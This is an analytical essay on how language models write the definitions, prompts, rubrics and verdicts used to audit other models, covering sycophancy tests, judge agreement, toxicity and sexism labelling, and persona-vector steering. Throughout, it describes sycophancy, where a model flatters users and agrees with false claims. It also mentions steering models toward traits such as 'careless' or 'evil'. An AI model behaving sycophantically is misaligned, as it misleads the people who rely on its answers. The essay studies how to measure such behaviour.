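# Circularity when language models define the concepts used to audit language models

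## How language models came to define the tests for language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train the large ones further to be assistants that answer questions, write code and hold conversations, and then developers and outside researchers test the result. Some tests, such as those of arithmetic, have an answer key, but tests for traits such as flattering users, deceiving them or resisting shutdown do not. Somebody has to define the trait, devise situations that might bring it out, and decide whether a given answer shows it.

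Language models increasingly define the tests for language models. The target model is the one under test. A generator model writes definitions, prompts or scenarios, and a judge model scores the target's answers, normally using a rubric (a set of written scoring instructions). A single model can fill two or all three of these roles. If the models rely on the same mistaken or incomplete concept of the trait being tested, the stages of the test can all be consistent with each other and the result can still be wrong.

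### Where a model enters: the case of sycophancy

Sycophancy is roughly the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It is a convenient trait to follow because researchers have delegated every stage of testing for it to language models.

The first stage is the definition, and people have not agreed on how to define sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four things that researchers have measured as sycophancy: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their politics, and failing to question how they frame a request for advice. *SyPS* (2026) uses a different proxy for each of its three datasets: how often a model agrees, how often GPT-4 labels its answers sycophantic, and how often it tells people in a dispute that they are not in the wrong. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues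 (2025) reviewed the literature in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found five basic ways of measuring sycophancy, but no study that measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

A language model can help define what a test measures by expanding a person's short definition. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing tool from the AI developer Anthropic. For "delusional sycophancy", the researchers supplied two example conversations and one sentence about an AI that validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. A model then expanded this into a detailed account of the behaviour, which later stages of the tool reuse.

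Language models also write the test prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts Ethan Perez and colleagues among the first to have models write such tests. In 2022 they found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. In one item from their dataset, a user introduces herself as a 53-year-old liberal politician from Seattle and then asks how serious a problem offensive speech is. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) had one model propose misconceptions for an imaginary student to defend and another filter and tidy them. They crossed the resulting 360 misconceptions, in six subjects, with three levels of student confidence and three kinds of pressure on the tutor to make 3,240 test dialogues.

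Researchers use machine-written labels when they look inside the network. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the whole sequence on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model first wrote a neutral answer to each prompt. It then rewrote that answer three times to be increasingly sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction, which gave seven levels from −3 to +3. The researchers passed the model's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into many simpler features (65,536 here), and kept the features whose average activity rose step by step with the level. Each feature came with a feature label, a short description of what it responds to. Some labels fitted the trait, such as one about formal honorific greetings, but the researchers rated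 another, "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities", inadequate and ran the labelling again on their own data.

In the last step, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from −10 (extreme rejection of the user's view) to +10 (extreme sycophancy). Its scores followed the seven levels closely, with a rank correlation of 0.887, but the answers that Llama wrote as neutral scored 6.04 on average, well towards the sycophantic end. Bohacek and colleagues take this as more evidence that assistant models lean sycophantic by default. They may be right, but the neutral point may also differ between Llama and Gemini. Ratings by people could help distinguish these explanations, while more scores from models would not.

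Their detection result has a similar problem. A simple classifier using only the selected features sorted answers into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the text, managed 60.0 to 63.9%. Both were scored against the level that the researchers had asked Llama to write at. The classifier therefore recovered the instruction very well, but its accuracy doesn't show whether a reader would recognise the resulting answers as sycophantic. Gemini's low score could mean that Gemini judged poorly or that the categories were flawed.

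### Why the practice spread

Researchers turned to language models mostly to save money and time. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard reason, that human evaluation is expensive and scales badly. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues collected ratings from 877 people, who each read one conversation, spent about ten to twelve minutes on the whole task and received between £1.20 and £1.80. Gupta and colleagues generated 300 test conversations for each of four traits on each of sixteen models, 19,200 in all, and needed only a few days to devise and produce the tests. At £1.80 per conversation, one human reading of each would cost about £35,000 and take more than 3,000 hours. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model rated 10,019 conversations, and people rated only a sample, as a check.

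A hand-built benchmark covers one behaviour, but a tool that starts from a sentence describing a trait needs only a new sentence to test for another. An auditor who wants to examine fifty traits has few alternatives to such a tool.

The saving brings a circle with it: the same idea of the trait guides the production of the evidence and then its grading. Suppose a generator's notion of sycophancy is mostly enthusiasm. It will write gushing answers as its positive examples. The average difference in internal activity between gushing and flat answers will become the trait direction, the pattern that stands for sycophancy inside the network, and a judge with the same notion will confirm that strengthening this pattern makes the target more sycophantic. Cool, deferential agreement with a falsehood never enters the test, and no number in the results reveals the gap. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which concerns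 the automatic grading of written reports, lists "circular judgments" among the known risks and notes that they can arise by accident, through a shared underlying model or merely a similar prompt. (Judges may also score their own writing too generously. That bias, self-preference, is a narrower problem.)

### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to validate a test when there is no adequate criterion for the attribute it measures. In one example, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain figure have "compulsive rigidity", and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist is also only sampling the trait. One rating is based on the patient having leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is no better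 evidence of the trait than counting the dots.

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is named for. When no single criterion can settle that, Cronbach and Meehl look for a pattern of results. For example, people should score higher on a test of proneness to anxiety if their palms sweat more after they learn they failed an exam, or if their friends rate them as more tense. Their scores should be almost unrelated to social class.

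Reliability requires only that repeated measurements agree with one another. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Methods can be more or less independent, so there is no sharp line between the two. Campbell and Fiske also collected cases in which the method affected the scores more than the trait did. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, children's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings were consistent enough, but they probably measured something like how much the children liked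 each other in general.

Judge models seem to have the same fault. Rehani and colleagues' scale has three facets: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Their raters read conversations with a chatbot instructed either to flatter users or to challenge their views. In two separate samples, people rated the flattering chatbot only about 0.4 points higher on excitement, on a five-point scale. Three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored a larger set of 838 conversations from the same pool and rated it 1.9 to 2.2 points higher.

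Rehani and colleagues seem too generous when they conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. They base this on the models telling the two chatbots apart on every facet, but on the one facet where people saw little difference, the models reported nearly as large a gap as on the other two. A single overall impression of sycophancy, applied to each question, would produce this pattern. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes the same tendency in judge models more generally. They often apply their own reading of the criteria instead of the written one, and they conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

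A direction in a model's internal activity can be stable without strongly affecting the model's answers. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) extracted directions for six occupational roles from two models, thirty times per role, and got nearly the same direction for each role every time. They then steered the models by adding these directions to their internal activity as they wrote. Steering raised the share of answers that were fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen but by at most 7.0 points in Llama, although Llama's directions had passed the same stability tests.

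### What agreement between two judges is worth

A common remedy is to add a second judge and report how often the two agree. Suppose each judge errs on a fraction *e* of yes-or-no items, and that their errors correlate at *r*. Both err on *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*) of the items. With *e* at 10%, the results are these:

| Correlation of errors | Both err | The judges agree | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
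|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 86.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

When two judges make independent errors, relying on their agreement cuts the error rate from 10% to about 1.2%. At a correlation of 0.5, most of that benefit is gone. The middle column shows that judges agree more often as their errors become more alike, so a researcher who chose the pair that agreed more often would choose the worse pair. How strongly the errors of real models correlate is an empirical question.

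Kasneci and Kasneci, who used two judge models, report disagreement between the judges as a sign of unreliable verdicts. They also recommend that people check a subset of verdicts where they can, which matters because an error that both judges make looks like a sound verdict. Shared errors are a real danger in tutoring, where, they note, a tutor politely correcting a student can look much like one politely giving in. If people reviewed 100 verdicts on which the judges agreed and overturned 10, each judge would have to be wrong on 25% of all items, assuming their errors were independent and equally common. But an error rate of 15% would give about the same result if the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5. The number of overturned verdicts is therefore not enough to determine how often each judge is wrong or how often they make the same mistakes.

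*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) shows how little a second judge can add. The study used GPT-4o-mini to sort 5,000 answers into five classes, according to the kind of sycophantic or other behaviour behind them, and to score how sycophantic each answer was. "To rule out judge-circularity", the researchers repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same rubric. The two sets of sycophancy scores correlated at 0.95, but the judges named the right class only 57.8% and 57.5% of the time (guessing would give 20%). They gave the same label to 74.8% of the answers. Since both can have been right on at most 57.5%, they agreed on a wrong label for at least 17.3% of the answers, or at least 23% of those they agreed on. The researchers interpret the results to mean that the classes cannot be told apart from the text alone. That may be so, but a rubric that put the boundaries between classes in the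 wrong places would give the same figures, and repeating the scoring with another model and the same rubric does not test for that.

### Is the circle unavoidable?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that evaluation by language models is "circular by construction" in systems built in the usual way. On their account, a statement is warranted only if a chain of sound inferences connects it to observations. A database query or a sensor reading supplies an observation, but a language model supplies only another statement. Their argument assumes that a system treats statements from all its models as interchangeable, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets model-written statements affect which other statements it accepts. When a second model checks a first model's claim in such a system, the check adds no observation, and the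 claim's standing comes to depend on another claim of the same kind. They add that neither a better model nor a better-calibrated judge can fix this circularity.

The claim about better models follows from Romanchuk and Bondar's premises, but the claim about calibration is harder to accept. Calibrating a judge usually means comparing its scores with human labels, and by their own definition new observations add warrant. They could answer that the labels support only the labelled items, and that extending them to the rest takes a further inference. That is true, but it is an ordinary sampling problem and doesn't make calibration impossible. Their result is also about justification, so a circular test can still give the right answer even though it cannot show that the answer is right.

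*When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* (johnswentworth, 2024), which comes from outside the literature on judges, offers a more hopeful view. It argues that definitions fail when they are redundant, not because they are circular. Mathematics has many harmless circular definitions. The equations *x* = 2*y* and *y* = *x* + 1 define each quantity through the other, and only *x* = −2 and *y* = −1 satisfy both. If the second equation were *y* = *x*/2, it would only repeat the first, and any value of *x* would work. The post compares this redundant case to a landlord who explains that a big dog is one that isn't small and a small dog is one that isn't big.

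Clustering algorithms, which sort data points into groups, depend on a harmless circular definition. A group's centre is the average of its members, and its members are the points nearest to its centre. The algorithm guesses the centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, recomputes the centres, and repeats until they stop moving. It usually settles on one of a small number of answers, because the data constrain both definitions.

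Cronbach and Meehl gave the older example of the mercury thermometer. People first trusted it because its readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They stopped treating touch as the standard once the thermometer gave steadier melting points and simpler gas laws than touch ever had. Because this evidence did not depend on touch, it ended the circularity of judging the thermometer by touch.

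The reply works only if some of the data come from elsewhere. In clustering, the data points exist before the algorithm runs, and the algorithm cannot change them. In many model-written tests, a model writes the data too, including the contrast prompts (paired instructions, one asking the target to show the trait and one asking it not to) and often the questions and the rubric. If the rubric merely restates the contrast prompts, it adds no information, like a second equation that repeats the first. The two views therefore disagree less than they appear to. To judge a particular test, it helps to ask which parts the models did not write and whether those parts could have contradicted the expected result.

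*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) has a partial example. The researchers steered two models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, away from agreeing with a user's stated opinion on philosophical questions. They used ready-made directions for general roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which others had extracted without any data about sycophancy. Nothing about how these directions were extracted guaranteed that they would work, yet they rivalled one built for the purpose from about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers. The method was not fully independent of sycophancy data, though, because the researchers still used such data to choose how strongly to apply the directions.

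## Concepts such as sexism and toxicity, defined and applied by models

People have labelled large collections of online posts for sexism or toxicity, usually following a written definition. A researcher can give a language model a definition, have it label the same posts, and compare its labels with the human ones. Most traits that auditors test for have no comparable set of human labels, so sexism and toxicity are good cases for studying how a definition affects a judge model's labels.

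### Nine experts and 27 definitions of sexism

In *Tell Me What You Know About Sexism*, Reuver, Sen and colleagues (2025) recruited nine researchers who study sexism. Each participant first wrote a definition alone. They then had up to ten exchanges with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, picked the best definition it produced, and edited that into a third, "co-created" version. The team put each of the 27 definitions into the same prompt and had GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, label 2,500 texts as sexist or not, 500 from each of five existing datasets. GPT-4o made 67,500 decisions in total.

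The decisions were scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 when the labelling is perfect. The average score was 0.765 with the model-written definitions, 0.762 with the co-created ones, and 0.532 with the experts' own.

The near tie between the first two means little, because two experts returned GPT-3.5's text unchanged and five only tidied it, for instance by deleting the chatbot's offer to answer further questions. The gap between the experts and GPT-3.5 was larger, but it varied a great deal by dataset. On a collection of tweets and survey items, all three kinds of definition scored between 0.81 and 0.83, with the experts' slightly ahead. On Reddit comments, of which only about one in nine was sexist, the model-written definitions scored 0.620 and the experts' 0.397.

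### Better definitions, or more familiar wording?

GPT-3.5 may simply have written better definitions. Some of the experts' definitions were poor instructions. One described a view of someone's identity that rests on social beliefs and may not match their actual abilities, without mentioning sex or gender. GPT-3.5's definitions were also longer, averaging about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with the experts' 34, but length alone is not the explanation, because the experts' longer definitions tended to score worse than their shorter ones on all five datasets.

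The other possibility is that the wording of GPT-3.5's definitions suited GPT-4o, the model that applied them. Nearly all of the definitions contain some version of the same stock phrase, about prejudice, discrimination or stereotyping based on gender. GPT-4o comes from the same developer and presumably learned from much of the same text, so the phrase may have done little more than prompt it to use the concept of sexism it already had. The human labels may also match that concept, since one of the five datasets defines sexism in almost the same words. If so, an expert's definition that was more careful but less conventional would score lower because of that difference.

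In two further runs, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did the labelling and scored 0.703 with the experts' definitions and 0.699 with the model-written ones. Better definitions should have helped Llama too, but its scores hardly varied between definitions, so it may have made little use of any of them.

The second run also used GPT-4o, but the gap nearly vanished, with the experts' definitions scoring 0.748 and the model-written ones 0.760. Reuver and colleagues had raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0 to 0.7, and cut the maximum answer length from 200 tokens to 20. They attribute the change to temperature, but extra randomness should not normally raise a score from 0.532 to 0.748. Something else may have lowered the scores for the experts' definitions in the first run, perhaps the "can't say" option that the prompt allowed. Until the cause is known, the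 large gap in that run is weak evidence for either explanation.

Work on rubrics is also inconclusive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier shown only a rubric's text, without the answer being judged, could predict a judge's verdict better than chance. The paper connects this to ambiguous wording. That may be part of the explanation, but some criteria are also harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the rubric. Contrary to the sexism result, *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with human ones, and extra computation did not close the gap. The people who wrote the human rubrics could presumably see the benchmark's cases, whereas Reuver and colleagues' experts wrote a general definition of a word.

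### Toxicity under different definitions

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked more directly whether a model applies the definition it receives or the concept it already has. They tested nine models, released between 2023 and early 2025, on five datasets with different definitions. One set of tweets is labeled only for hatred aimed at a group identity such as race or religion, another for any profanity or insult, and a set of forum comments for anything rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, the three researchers give the example "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game but is not hate speech.

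The familiarity score measured how closely a model's description of a concept, in its own words, matched the dataset's definition. Six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning, compared the two, and the score was the average similarity. Across 54 pairings of a model with a dataset, including a sixth dataset added for this test, familiarity correlated with accuracy at 0.41 after adjusting for some datasets being harder than others. Models that had memorised more of the texts, as measured by how faithfully they could continue a text from its opening, were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

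A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. That correlation was measured with prompts that named the concept without defining it. When the prompt included the dataset's definition, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer clearly different from zero. A drop would be expected if a supplied definition partly replaces the model's own concept.

Casanova and colleagues took the messages that a model had mislabelled without a definition and found that fuller prompts corrected only 34.8% of these errors. That figure pools many prompts, including some that supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, so it doesn't directly show how many errors the right definition would correct.

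Their other numbers allow a rough estimate. With the right definition, the models changed 11.3% of their labels, and accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.0%. Because the labels are yes or no, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so about 6.5% of the messages must have gone from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong. The models also corrected about a third of their original errors (19.7% of messages), but they introduced about three new errors for every four they corrected.

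Some of the "errors" that models didn't correct may be cases where the human label is doubtful. The researchers repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce one known bias in such labels, and no model corrected more than 38.2% of its errors, but its labels would still reflect ordinary disagreement about rudeness. Prompting was least effective on confident errors. It corrected 20.8% of wrong labels when the model had reported more than 90% confidence, compared with 51.8% at 60 to 70% confidence. In a separate test, the researchers showed models a few labelled examples, then the definition, and then asked them to reconsider, which corrected 18.7% of errors in total.

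Examples may show what a concept covers better than a definition does, at least for some concepts. On two other tasks, detecting irony and telling subjective from objective sentences, adding the definition raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%, while four labelled examples raised it to 78.8%. Examples had no such advantage for toxicity.

### What happened when the definition was wrong

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions that belonged to other datasets. Average accuracy was 80.3%, the same as with no definition, but the definitions did change which messages the models labelled toxic. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on someone's identity, lowered the share of messages labelled toxic by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones raised it by 9 to 13. For comments on Fox News articles, accuracy ranged from 61.6% under a definition written for gaming chat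 to 78.4% under one written for hate speech on Twitter.

One interpretation that would reconcile these results is that a definition mostly makes a model stricter or more lenient overall, while the model's existing concept still strongly influences which messages seem worst. The experiments do not test this explanation in isolation.

The models' stated confidence was about the same whether the definitions were right or wrong. It averaged 88.1% with the right definitions and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. Casanova and colleagues call this a critical calibration failure, which seems harsh, because nothing in a message reveals which definition the researcher had in mind. They acknowledge this when they describe the confidence as certainty given the instructions. Even if the criticism is too harsh, someone running a test cannot use a high confidence score to show that the judge received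 a suitable definition.

### A correct definition, wrongly used

The familiarity score uses a model's description of a concept as evidence of the concept the model applies. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this evidence in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Teachers accept a correct definition as a sign of understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, its correct definition is much weaker evidence. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages.

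Researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They misclassified about 28% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and failed 40% of the tasks that required writing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

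Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define these concepts make the same mistakes. They argue from examples that such people would not make them. The argument is convincing for rhymes but less so for their psychology items, which included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A person could define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still be unsure whether a stranger's post shows it.

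A second test measured whether models agree with themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified its own text. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means no better than guessing, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. Their error scores on human-labeled examples, measured on a similar scale, were 0.47 and 0.53. DeepSeek-R1 was almost perfectly consistent with itself but only slightly better than GPT-4o at applying the concepts, so researchers who relied on self-agreement would have badly overrated it.

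The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably make far fewer of these mistakes. But a model that defines a concept correctly may still misapply it, so someone has to check how each new model applies each concept.

### Counterexamples that people reject

Philosophers improve definitions by finding counterexamples and revising the definitions to fix them. An auditor might hope to use language models to refine the definition of a trait in the same way. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tried this with 20 ordinary concepts. Each chain began with a simple definition, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One instance of a model proposed a case that the definition would get wrong, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. Some chains ran for ten rounds with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, and others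 ran for fifty rounds with three models from different developers taking turns at random.

Five people, the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples without knowing which round they came from. Opus judged the same 60. The people accepted 32% of them on average, and Opus accepted 60%. Comparing Opus with each person on each item gives 300 pairs of verdicts, whose breakdown follows from the reported figures:

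| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 |

People rejected 53% of what Opus accepted but accepted only 10% of what it rejected. The five people and Opus all agreed on the best cases. For example, Opus offered a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself as a counterexample to the definition of a game as something people do for fun, and everyone agreed that poker is still a game. They disagreed about children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus counted it as a game, citing how developmental psychologists and game theorists use the word, but four of the five people said it was not one.

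The five human raters may be wrong about make-believe, and they are a small group that includes two of the study's designers. Still, when Opus and the people disagree, Opus is far more often the lenient one, and the usual measure of agreement does not show this. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was between 0.23 and 0.46 for Opus and each person, and between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of people. By that measure, Opus appears to agree with people at least as well as they agree with each other. Its leniency shows only in a comparison of how much each rater accepts.

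This leniency matters for the repair loop because a model that revises a definition to handle an invalid counterexample is making an unnecessary change. In the fifty-round chains, definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid, by its lenient standard, fell from 48% to 9%. The later definitions read like lists of special cases. An auditor could easily mistake the added length of a trait definition produced this way for thoroughness.

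### Do models organise traits as people do?

A model could misapply individual definitions and still represent fairly well overall which traits go together. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared how people and a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, relate traits to one another. For people, they used 77 million ratings that volunteers had given to fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two scales count as close if the same characters score high on both. For the model, they had it act out both ends of each scale, extracted a trait direction from each pair of performances, and measured how similar the directions were.

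Across all 73,920 pairs of the 385 scales, the human and model similarities correlated at 0.765, or 0.708 without the pairs that people treat as near-synonyms. The two main dimensions in the model were roughly intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had found in human judgements in 1968.

No model produced the human ratings, so this comparison could have failed. But it was not fully independent, because some of the human data shaped the model side. To get stronger performances, the researchers told Qwen to play particular characters, chosen because people had rated them highest or lowest on the relevant scale. On the 220 scales where extraction also worked without character names, the correlation was 0.775 with the names and 0.635 without them. The lower figure is fairer and still far above chance. It means the human and model results share about 40% of their variation.

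The names also fixed Qwen's frequent failure to act out the unpleasant end of a scale when given only the trait word. Without the names, Qwen produced too few usable answers at the harmful end of 18 of 54 morally loaded scales, so the method lost many of the traits that a safety test is most likely to measure.

Agreement also varied by trait. It was 0.92 for empath versus psychopath, but about zero for insider versus outsider and for aloof versus obsessed. Geng and colleagues attribute the low agreement to human ratings that carry little information on some scales. That explanation fits Coke versus Pepsi, where agreement was also low, better than it fits aloof versus obsessed.

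They then used the directions to read personality from the quoted lines of 256 characters whom Qwen had not played. The resulting profiles correlated with the human ones at a median of 0.33. Some of the misses are instructive. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, and his lines came out as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as warm. The directions had picked up his manner of speaking. An audit for sycophancy depends on just this kind of distinction, between an answer that is warm in tone and one that gives way on substance. A model can place warmth and honesty in roughly the right positions relative to hundreds of other traits and still confuse the two in a particular answer. (This is also evidence from one small model, and it doesn't show that the model uses these directions when it judges text.)

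### Giving a judge a human definition

An auditor who suspects that models share a mistaken idea of a trait could write the definition by hand. A model then no longer supplies the definition, but the judge model still has to interpret it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a detailed rubric that OpenAI published for detecting political bias. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which political traditions understand differently, so the judge model has to settle what they mean in borderline cases. A longer rubric may help, but it adds more such terms.

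Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the judge has followed the definition. In Casanova and colleagues' tests, average accuracy differed by only 1.7 percentage points between right and wrong definitions, but the share of messages labelled toxic differed by about 25 points between the most restrictive and most permissive definitions. An audit usually reports a share like this, such as how often a target model flatters its users, so its main result is the one most affected by how the judge interprets the definition.

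Cases are informative when the human definition and the judge's usual concept lead to different verdicts. The insult to a fellow player is one such case. For sycophancy, an auditor could use unenthusiastic agreement with a false claim. If the two concepts differ on 5% of the items in a test, a judge that ignores the definition and applies its own concept without error will still match the definition on the other 95%. A test set made up of clear cases cannot reveal such a judge, however many people check its verdicts.

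An auditor can also swap in a different definition and check whether the verdicts change on the items where they should and stay the same on the rest. Researchers have begun to build datasets that test how well models apply a definition, separately from how they choose one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides 2,458 human-labeled items for checking whether judges correctly apply the criteria they receive. Its items concern research reports and programming tasks, where a criterion is often a matter of fact or format. To build a similar dataset for a trait like sycophancy, people would first have to agree on how to label the borderline cases.

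## Personality directions extracted from model-written prompts

Researchers can also use one model's written description of a trait to measure that trait inside another model. As a language model writes, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers, called its internal activity. Researchers extract trait directions, also called persona vectors, from this activity and use them to detect traits and to strengthen or weaken them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses them to audit models for 53 traits.

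The usual way to find a trait direction starts from a description of the trait in words, which language models use to produce almost everything needed for the later steps. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and many others have adopted it with small changes. The resulting direction can still seem more objective than a judge's opinion of a text, because its numbers come from the network itself.

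### From a description to a direction

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the procedure to find directions for ten traits, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. One trait is "consistent", their name for low openness. Their description of it mentions a preference for routine, tradition and practicality.

The generator model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used each description to write five pairs of contrast prompts, forty questions, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. In the published example, one contrast prompt has the instruction to "prioritize traditional and established methods", and its partner calls for "innovative and novel approaches". One of the questions is how a company should update its business strategy. The rubric describes consistent behaviour as "preferring traditional and conventional approaches, sticking to established methods".

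The target model then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) combined ten prompts with forty questions to get 400 answers from a small Llama model. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer for the trait. The researchers kept an answer to a trait-promoting prompt only if it scored above 50, and an answer to the opposite prompt only if it scored below 50. Some papers, such as *Persona Matters* (2026), also drop answers that the judge finds incoherent.

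The direction is the difference between two averages:

*v* = (1/*n*₊) Σ *h*(*x*₊) − (1/*n*₋) Σ *h*(*x*₋)

Here *x*₊ runs over the *n*₊ kept answers that show the trait, and *x*₋ over the *n*₋ kept answers that do not. The term *h*(*x*) is the activity at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of an answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the model that Feng and colleagues used for extraction, *h*(*x*) is a list of 3,584 numbers. If the list had only two numbers, and the group averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction would be (4, 0). The second number is 0 because its average is the same in both groups.

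To steer the model, the researchers add *αv*, a multiple of the direction *v*, to the layer's activity *h* while the model writes. A positive *α* should strengthen the trait and a negative one weaken it. The judge then scores the steered answers with the same rubric as before. With *α* at 2, the average "careless" score in PERSONA rose from 2.8 to 96.2. The "self-interested" score rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training.

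The same idea of the trait guides nearly every step:

| Step | Who or what does it | How the idea of the trait enters |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Researchers or a model | States the idea |
| Contrast prompts | Generator | Tell the target what to act out |
| Questions | Generator | Set up situations where the trait should show |
| Rubric | Generator | Tells the judge what counts as the trait |
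| Filtering | Judge | Removes answers that do not fit the rubric |
| Averaging | Arithmetic | Turns the remaining answers into a direction |
| Choice of layer | Judge's scores | Favours the layer where steering best fits the rubric |
| Scoring of steered answers | Judge | Applies the rubric again |

Steering can still fail, since a direction might have no effect on the answers or make them incoherent. The weak result for self-interest shows that strong steering isn't guaranteed. Successful steering is good evidence that the direction changes something the judge recognises, but much weaker evidence that the direction is named correctly.

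In ordinary English, a consistent adviser gives the same advice when asked the same question twice. Neither the contrast prompts nor the rubric in the printed example mentions this. Steering raised the "consistent" score from 51.1 to 79.5, but the steered model could have become less consistent in the ordinary sense without the score reflecting it. Feng and colleagues explain what they mean by the word, so they haven't made a mistake, but an auditor who sees only the label could easily assume the ordinary meaning.

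### Descriptions written by models, and directions by the hundred

In some projects, people still write the description. *Concept definitions* lists 20 concepts, each with a human-written definition that GPT-5 expands into five pairs of contrast prompts and 200 questions. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 receives only the name of a trait, such as "playful" or "acerbic", and writes a one-sentence description itself. It then writes the contrast prompts and the rubric in a single output, so the rubric is hardly an independent check on the prompts.

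That project also drops its filter if fewer than five answers on either side pass the judge, and uses all the answers, including those that failed. This happened only for "evil", the trait a safety researcher would probably care about most. The project uses its directions to shape the rewards a model receives in training, so a poorly defined direction could change the model as well as mislead someone about it.

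Automation makes it practical to extract hundreds of directions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 275 roles, from "gamer" to "oracle", and then for 240 traits, in three target models with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. They developed the list of roles with Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five prompts for each role. Each target model answered 240 questions under each prompt. This produced 1,200 answers per role, or 330,000 per model for the roles alone, of which people could have read only a small sample. GPT-4.1-mini judged how fully each answer played its role.

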